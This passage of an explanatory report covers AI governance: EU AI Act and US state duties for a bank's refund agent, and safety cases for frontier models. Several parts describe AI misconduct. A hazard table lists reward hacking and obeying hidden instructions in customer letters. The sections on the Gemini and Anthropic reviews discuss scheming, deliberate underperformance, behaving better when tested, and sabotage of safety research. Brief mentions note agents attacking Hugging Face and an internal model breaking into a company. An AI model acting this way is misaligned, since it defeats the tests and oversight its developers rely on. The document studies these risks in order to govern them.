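The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks society can absorb this. About a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos's weights had become public in April. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it, and now expects an expensive period in which the industry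 has to change how it works with software. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A thief with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page.

Black October is hard to interpret because the number of disclosures rises when defenders find more flaws, which is good if they repair them in time, and because closed models were also finding flaws. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Even if open models help defenders more overall, some people could be worse off. O'Keefe argued in another essay from May 2024 that wide access to a technology that favours defence can still increase risk. For example, the bank might repair its software within a day while a small clinic takes months.

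Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed the basis of their argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for looking beyond the model was that it lacked context. Now they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it unwise to depend on aligning models or restricting access to them.

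The newer argument is harder to answer with better technology, because even if one developer built a model that understood every situation and never misbehaved, an attacker could use a different model. But the article announces a new research organisation and its plans, so it offers little evidence that society can become resilient quickly enough.

Whether society's defences can be ready in time depends on the danger. A browser maker can patch millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect people against a new disease that fast. A reader of the 2024 essay suggested better ventilation in buildings and better preparation for pandemics. Both are worth having because of ordinary viruses, but they would take years, far longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones. Relying on society's own defences is therefore much more reasonable for phishing and browser flaws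 than for engineered diseases, where developers have a stronger case for filtering training data or withholding the weights.

Defences outside AI systems also shift costs to other people. A bank, for example, has to pay for mail scanners and faster updates even if it never uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that developers should pay part of these costs, because they profit from the beneficial uses of their models, but that the law had no way to make them.

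## How does the law divide duties between those who build models and those who deploy them?

Lawmakers have started to give developers and deployers separate duties, but have mostly not tried to make developers share those costs. The most detailed set of duties is in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many of the duties and adding a ban. US states have passed narrower laws aimed at the few companies that train the most capable models.

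### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in one chapter and AI systems in others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended law. Three of the roles defined there matter to the bank:

- A **model provider** develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.
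- A **system provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and either sells it or starts using it under its own name.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

One company can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, provides both the models behind ChatGPT and ChatGPT itself.

A model provider has the same duties whatever customers do with the model, but has more if the model carries "systemic risk", which means roughly that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A system provider's duties depend mainly on the system's intended purpose. They are heaviest for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and for AI that keeps products such as medical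 devices safe. This division is close to the one between upstream and downstream safety.

| Party | Main duties | What the party must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document training and test results; tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Research evidence and written policy |
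| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also attack the model to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Research evidence and working controls |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test against thresholds set in advance, build in automatic logs and a way for people to stop the system | All three |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, suspend use if it becomes dangerous | Written policy and working controls |
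| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | A working control |

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the documentation in the first row, unless the model carries systemic risk.

### The duties that apply to the refund agent

Suppose the bank has customers in Ireland, so the Act applies to its agent even though the bank's head office is in London. The bank built the agent around a model it bought and runs the agent under its own name. The bank is therefore both system provider and deployer, and the model's developer is the model provider.

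The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a model provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The bank doesn't become a model provider by writing a system prompt or adding a filter, and it probably wouldn't become one by training an adapter on its past correspondence.

Refunding fees isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the bank's duties are light. It must help its staff understand AI, tell customers they are dealing with an AI agent and, as far as technically feasible, mark the agent's text as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that, under new Commission guidelines, an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

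The Act does not require the bank to build the £100 check, the separate reader or the daily payment limit for this agent. The bank has its own reason to build them, because it loses the money if they are missing.

The position changes if the agent starts to assess whether customers can afford an overdraft, because the Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except when detecting financial fraud. The Act also exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. That exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as credit assessments normally do.

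### How a deployer becomes a provider

If the bank had bought a finished agent from a supplier instead, it would start as a deployer only. Under Article 25, it would take on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it did any of these things:

1. It put its own name on a high-risk system that was already on the market.
2. It substantially modified a high-risk system that remained high-risk afterwards.
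3. It changed the purpose of another system so that the system became high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. For example, an engineer could add an instruction to a customer-service agent's system prompt to decide on overdraft requests as well. The bank would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, a formal assessment that the agent meets the Act's requirements, and an entry in an EU database.

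The supplier would stop being the legal provider of that system, but it would still have to help the bank by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out this help and allowed fines for suppliers that refuse it.

But a supplier owes none of it if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. According to Mayer Brown, draft Commission guidance treats a system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't rule out high-risk uses. Careful suppliers will therefore prohibit those uses, and a bank that ignores the prohibition could have all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

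The bank might still get some of that information in other ways. The model provider has to give general documentation to companies that build on its model. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with whoever supplies its model, tools or components on information and technical access. The text is unclear about how that paragraph applies to a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses, so the bank would be wise to settle the question before it changes the prompt.

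### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties in the overdraft example do not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
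| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on certain sexual imagery; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
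| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

For a year, therefore, model providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since August the Commission has been able, through its AI Office, to demand their documents, test a model itself and impose fines.

National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office supervises a system mainly when one company or group provides both the system and the model inside it, with exceptions for some systems of financial institutions. For the refund agent, the Commission oversees the developer's work on the model, and a national authority oversees the bank. If the agent failed because of a weakness in the model, the national authority could ask the Commission to use its powers over the developer.

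According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses will apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it later. A bank that introduced a credit-assessing agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting those duties. It would also have a reason to avoid redesigning the agent, even if a new design would be safer. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the systems are modified.

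### One ban with two standards

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is the clearest example of how one law can treat those who build AI systems and those who deploy them differently. It covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the law firm Cooley, systems already on the market get no exemption.

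A provider breaks the ban if it releases a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and correct misuse.

The introduction to the Digital Omnibus gives examples of safeguards. Cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse both act on the model. Content filters and abuse detection are deployment controls, and usage restrictions are policy. The provider can choose among them, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A written policy would therefore not be enough without working controls and test results. Where national law gives them a defence, researchers may try to make a system produce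 child abuse material to test its safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. For example, an advertising agency can lawfully make adverts with an image generator that has poor safeguards, and it doesn't break the ban if the generator produces a banned image by accident.

This division makes sense because the provider can add a filter that protects everyone, while the deployer knows what it is using the system for. The drafters also recognised that a model can't tell whether somebody has consented, so if a system is intended for intimate images of real people, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

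But some people fall under neither standard. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight image model with reasonable safeguards. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model to remove them and shares the result for free, and a teenager uses it to make a sexual image of an adult neighbour.

- The developer may have met its duty, if the fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification". The Act doesn't define that phrase, and fine-tuning of this kind can be quick and cheap.
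- The hobbyist may not count as having put the model on the market, because that requires a commercial activity.
- The teenager isn't a deployer, because the use was personal.

The neighbour would then have to rely on national criminal and privacy law, which the ban leaves in place.

### US rules for frontier developers

US lawmakers have based duties on the company's size and ambition rather than on how its product is used. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

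Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first for a state law.

The federal government has instead used a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

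| Rule | Binding? | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A written policy and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | A written policy and faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | A written policy; from 2028, also evidence for an independent auditor |
| White House accord | No | A safety team and evidence for an outside auditor; standards for internal controls to follow |

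The state laws don't specify which filters or monitoring a developer must build. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework but can be penalized for not following it, so a control promised there becomes enforceable. This makes the frameworks more important, but they are often vague, for example about who is responsible for each risk. A developer that promises little also has few commitments that can be enforced.

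Audits help with this only if auditors can judge the safeguards themselves. An auditor who is allowed to check only whether a company followed its own framework would have to pass a company that followed a weak one. The accord's timing creates a similar problem, because the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might be expected to apply them. A company can also abandon a voluntary commitment, although June's export-control order showed that the government has stronger tools.

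SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Any failure of the refund agent would fall far below these thresholds.

### What US law asks of deployers

None of these four arrangements gives the bank any duties as a deployer. In the United States, a deployer's duties come mostly from laws about particular activities, many of which apply whether or not the company uses AI:

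- **Lending.** Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. A lender that lets a model decide needs evidence of why it decided as it did.
- **Hiring.** Illinois employers have had to tell workers since January 2026 when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, which calls for a notice. New York City employers need an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, which calls for evidence.
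- **Dealing with customers.** Federal law forbids banks to deceive consumers, and this could cover an agent that gives them false information.

An American bank would thus have more duties under banking law than under AI law. The advantage is that a regulator can ask why a customer received the wrong answer without first deciding whether the agent counts as a model or a system. But most of these laws require a result and leave the bank to work out which controls will achieve it.

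### Harms that fall between the duties

In the earlier example, the bank's agent gave a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a payment. The model provider has met its obligations under the EU AI Act if it documented the model's limitations, since one customer's loss isn't a systemic risk. The bank has met its own if the customer knew they were dealing with an AI. The Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, so both companies can comply with it even though the customer lost the claim. The customer may still have a good case against the bank under consumer protection law, which continues to apply.

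When a developer updates its model, it must keep its documentation current, but the articles on general-purpose models don't expressly require it to warn the bank first or keep the old version running. If the agent assessed credit, an update could make it less accurate than it was when the bank formally assessed it, and the bank would be responsible even though it hadn't changed the system. The bank can protect itself by requiring notice and enough time to repeat its tests in its contract, if it has enough bargaining power to get those terms.

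The law covers the gym booking even less. If the same thing happened in the EU, the man on the waiting list would not be a deployer, because he used the agent for himself. The Act exempts free and open-source systems such as OpenClaw unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the disclosure rules, and moving somebody up a waiting list is not a high-risk use. The gym's booking software was presumably not AI. The person who lost a place could complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but it is hard to identify a duty that anyone broke.

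Tests before release are harder to classify. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that come from a model's development. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, an internal research model broke into a company. If an unreleased model did the same to a European company, the text would support the developer's argument that the Act didn't apply because the test came before release and was supposed to be a simulation. It would also support an argument by the Commission that the developer should have assessed this risk while developing the model.

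California's law is clearer on this point because it requires a large developer's framework to also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. A break-in at a single company would usually fall far below the state's threshold for a catastrophe.

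## Can the three kinds of evidence be joined in one argument that a system is safe enough?

The bank could meet all its legal duties and still not know whether its refund agent is safe enough to use. It has the developer's test results, an impact assessment signed by a manager, and logs from the payment software, all as separate records. Engineers in other industries combine such records in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

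Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Offshore energy, military aviation, healthcare and high-rise building later adopted them. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to argue that it has met that goal. This approach helps when a technology is too new for detailed standards. In Britain the goal is often to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

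The argument starts from a top claim, which rests on narrower claims that each need evidence. A reviewer can dispute the evidence, or accept it and still doubt that it supports the claim.

### Four arguments in one

McDermid and colleagues divide an AI safety case into four connected arguments, a structure they take from *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). For the bank, the division of work might look like this:

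| Argument | What it has to establish | Who supplies most of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | The benefits justify the remaining risks, and customers, or a regulator acting for them, accept the trade-offs | Policy staff and managers |
| System safety | The bank has found the hazards, and its checks, monitoring and human oversight control them | Engineers who build deployment controls, with policy staff assigning the oversight |
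| Purpose-specific model | The model handles refunds and questions about fees well enough | Researchers or testers working on the bank's own tasks |
| General-purpose model | The developer has dealt with dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | The developer's safety researchers, and the engineers who run its filters |

The four arguments don't exactly match the three kinds of work. The general-purpose argument, for instance, combines red-team results, which are research, with filters, which are deployment controls. McDermid and colleagues also put retrieval databases under the purpose-specific argument, because an outdated fee schedule would spoil even a very good model's answers.

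The ethics argument is the broadest, because it covers safety as one principle alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. Suppose the agent rejects honest claims more often when customers write in poor English. The payment checks would be working perfectly, and the system safety argument might not include the problem. The ethics argument would require somebody at the bank to either defend the difference or fix it.

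### A safety case for the refund agent

The bank's top claim might be that the agent, in its present configuration, is acceptably safe for answering customers' questions and refunding fees. Managers first have to decide what "acceptably safe" means. They might set three limits: wrong refunds must never total more than £20,000 a day, no customer may see another's account, and fewer than one conversation in 100,000 may contain advice that costs a customer serious money.

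| Sub-claim | Evidence | Does it survive a model update? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds can't exceed £20,000 a day | Code review and tests of a daily cap on everything the agent can pay out | Yes |
| The agent can't open another customer's account | Attempts to break its permissions | Yes |
| The agent rarely obeys instructions hidden in letters | The developer's attack tests, repeated by the bank on letters | No, test again |
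| Staff can stop a faulty agent within an hour | Practice drills, alerts and a named manager on duty | Mostly, though new faults may be harder to spot |
| The agent treats honest customers fairly | Refusal rates for different groups, with a manager's written judgement | No, test again |
| Fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains seriously harmful advice | Nothing strong enough | No |

The claim about the £20,000 is the easiest to defend because it holds even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads. If the cap covers all the agent's payments, the wrong payments can't add up to more than the cap. Training the model to resist hidden instructions still matters, since without it the bank might lose the full £20,000 every day.

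Current evidence cannot support the claim about harmful advice. To show a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 300,000 independent conversations with no harmful answers. Someone who knows the rules would have to check each conversation, which at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years for one employee. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to questions like those in the sample. An AI judge could check the conversations much faster, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent, which would be a common-cause failure.

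The bank could narrow its top claim to exclude financial advice and have the agent pass questions about it to an employee. The safety case would then have changed the product, which is probably the best reason for a bank to write one before launch.

### Tests without a setting

The bank can't simply copy the developer's evidence about hidden instructions, because the developer tested the model on web pages and computer code. The bank needs to know what happens when a customer's letter reaches an agent that can pay refunds. It would be hard for the bank to find out what mistakes the model tends to make, and the developer can't tell which of them would hurt this bank's customers.

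Car engineers use the term "safety element out of context" for a part they assess before knowing how it will be used. One example is the electric motor described earlier, which engineers had to analyse for every possible arrangement. They could list the places where a motor might go in a car, but nobody can list all the uses of a language model.

McDermid and colleagues suggest translating general types of AI failure, which they call "deviation classes", into hazards in a particular setting. The idea comes from an older method, the hazard and operability study, in which engineers review a design using prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". In a chemical plant, "too much" might mean too much pressure in a pipe.

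Their AI example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. The general failure type is distributional shift, meaning that conditions differ from those in the training data. To make this useful, engineers would ask which road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, because a smaller sign gives the car less time to react. Applied to the bank, the method might give:

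| General failure type | Question for the bank | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Did the model learn mostly from another country's banking rules? | It gives a customer the wrong deadline |
| Reward hacking | Does the bank tune the agent to close complaints quickly? | It closes complaints without solving them |
| Giving in to pressure | Can a customer's insistence change the outcome? | It pays a refund that the bank doesn't owe |
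| Following hidden instructions | Which outside documents does it read? | It asks for a £5,000 refund instead of £40 |

McDermid and colleagues call the proposal speculative. An engineer can specify what a pump should do, and therefore what counts as a deviation, but this is much harder to do for a general-purpose model. The method should work better for refunds, where the bank's records show the correct amount, than for financial advice.

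They also doubt that people could do this work by hand, because there are so many uses and models change so quickly. One tool they want would inject simulated failures into a model. The bank could build a crude version now by replacing the model with a script that repeatedly requests wrong refunds and recording which ones get through. This would measure how much harm a failing model could do, but the bank would still need attack tests on its own letters to find out how often the real model fails.

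### Sharing evidence

A single bank may also see too few failures to learn from. If a trick works in one conversation in a million and the bank has 100,000 conversations a month, it will see the trick work about once every ten months. Fifty such banks would together see it about five times a month. Lu and Bengio argue more broadly that some new risks will go unnoticed unless organisations and countries pool what they learn from failures and near misses.

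They propose an "assurance architecture" that produces evidence as a system runs. Before an agent takes an important action, ordinary software and separate supervisory models check whether the agent has permission and has the right target, and predict what is likely to happen. The surrounding software can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the action to a person or fall back to a safer option. It records the signals, the decision and the outcome, including any corrections people make afterwards.

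Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and others, could serve as a supervisory model. It would predict the consequences of actions but have no goals of its own. Its developers would not reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world, which is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. Lu and Bengio report no test of the whole architecture, so the design still needs to be evaluated and is not evidence that such a system is safe.

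The part most useful to the bank is what they call a relative assurance boundary. A developer can assess its model alone, then the model with its filters. The bank can treat that package as one component of its agent and assess the agent. A price-comparison site that lets customers use several banks' agents could treat each agent as a component in turn. At each level, assessors would need the evidence from the level below in a form they can use.

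Lu and Bengio want countries to collect evidence in common formats and trusted organisations to combine it. They accept that researchers still have to work out what to collect and how to protect privacy and commercial secrets. The records would also have to include each system's configuration, because a warning about one bank's AI agent is of little use to another bank if neither knows whether they run the same model with the same tools.

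Such records can contain customers' data, security weaknesses and embarrassing mistakes, so companies have reasons to keep them private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents inside four leading developers, offers some encouragement. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the four companies volunteered, and the study covered only one month.

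### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers of the most capable models have to make safety arguments about disasters that have not happened. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four groups: the model is unable to cause a disaster, controls would prevent one, the model reliably behaves as intended, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. None of the paper's sixteen example arguments received the top rating on all three criteria of practicality, strength and applicability to much more powerful models.

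Google DeepMind published an argument from inability for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.

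If both steps hold, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, mostly without Google DeepMind's help.

The reviewers disputed the first step with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. The CrowdStrike example is better because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were mistakes rather than secret sabotage,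 but they show that one bad change can do great damage before anyone reacts.

On the second step, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these skills on the test tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also hadn't specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

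So the published case had evidence from safety research but very little about the system or the organisation around it. The reviewers thought that behavioural tests alone could never justify a decision with such high stakes. They judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as a research exercise. They also praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

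### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports use a similar structure of claims and evidence without the name. The company released a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, together with an internal review and an outside review by METR (2025). In a later report, it argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or planting hidden flaws in code.

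METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show the limits of what the model could do alone. METR was also uncertain about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough.

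METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence to use, but a developer can't have it before release. It is also better evidence about everyday failures than about a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

Confidentiality was less of an obstacle here than it might have been. METR read the full report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The public has to trust METR's judgment that publishing the five redacted passages would disadvantage Anthropic and add little to public understanding of the risk, although METR thought Anthropic could have revealed part of one.

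Anthropic does not always get such a review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Paper safety

Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related concern that writing safety cases could distort researchers' thinking, and he would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence throughout development. In their view, AI developers use the term but tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers, by contrast, also rely on design decisions made long before the first test flight.

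OpenAI moved in that direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

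McDermid and colleagues suggest having a red team write an opposing "risk case", so that a regulator hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Barrett and colleagues wrote three opposing arguments about Gemini and recommend the practice, which suggests that organised opposition is useful under any name.

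No British law requires either document for frontier AI, although Britain has required safety cases in other fields for decades. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report published in November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims and the lack of evidence of safety before release.

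### When the model changes

Even a well-reviewed argument can quickly go out of date. METR found that Opus 4.6 differed enough from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's good behaviour gave little assurance about the newer one. In May 2026, METR published reviews of another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April.

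A single round of the Gemini review took three months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May, so a review of Opus 4.6 at that pace would have finished at about the time Opus 4.8 came out. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the Gemini argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and that developers are working to improve some of them because customers want models that understand their situation. They recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what new behaviour would invalidate it.

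The bank can do this for its agent more easily than a developer can for a frontier model. If its supplier announces an update, the claims about the daily cap and account permissions still hold, and the bank has to repeat only the tests that depend on the model. Until it finishes those tests, it could cut the daily cap from £20,000 to £2,000 and send the remaining refunds to employees.
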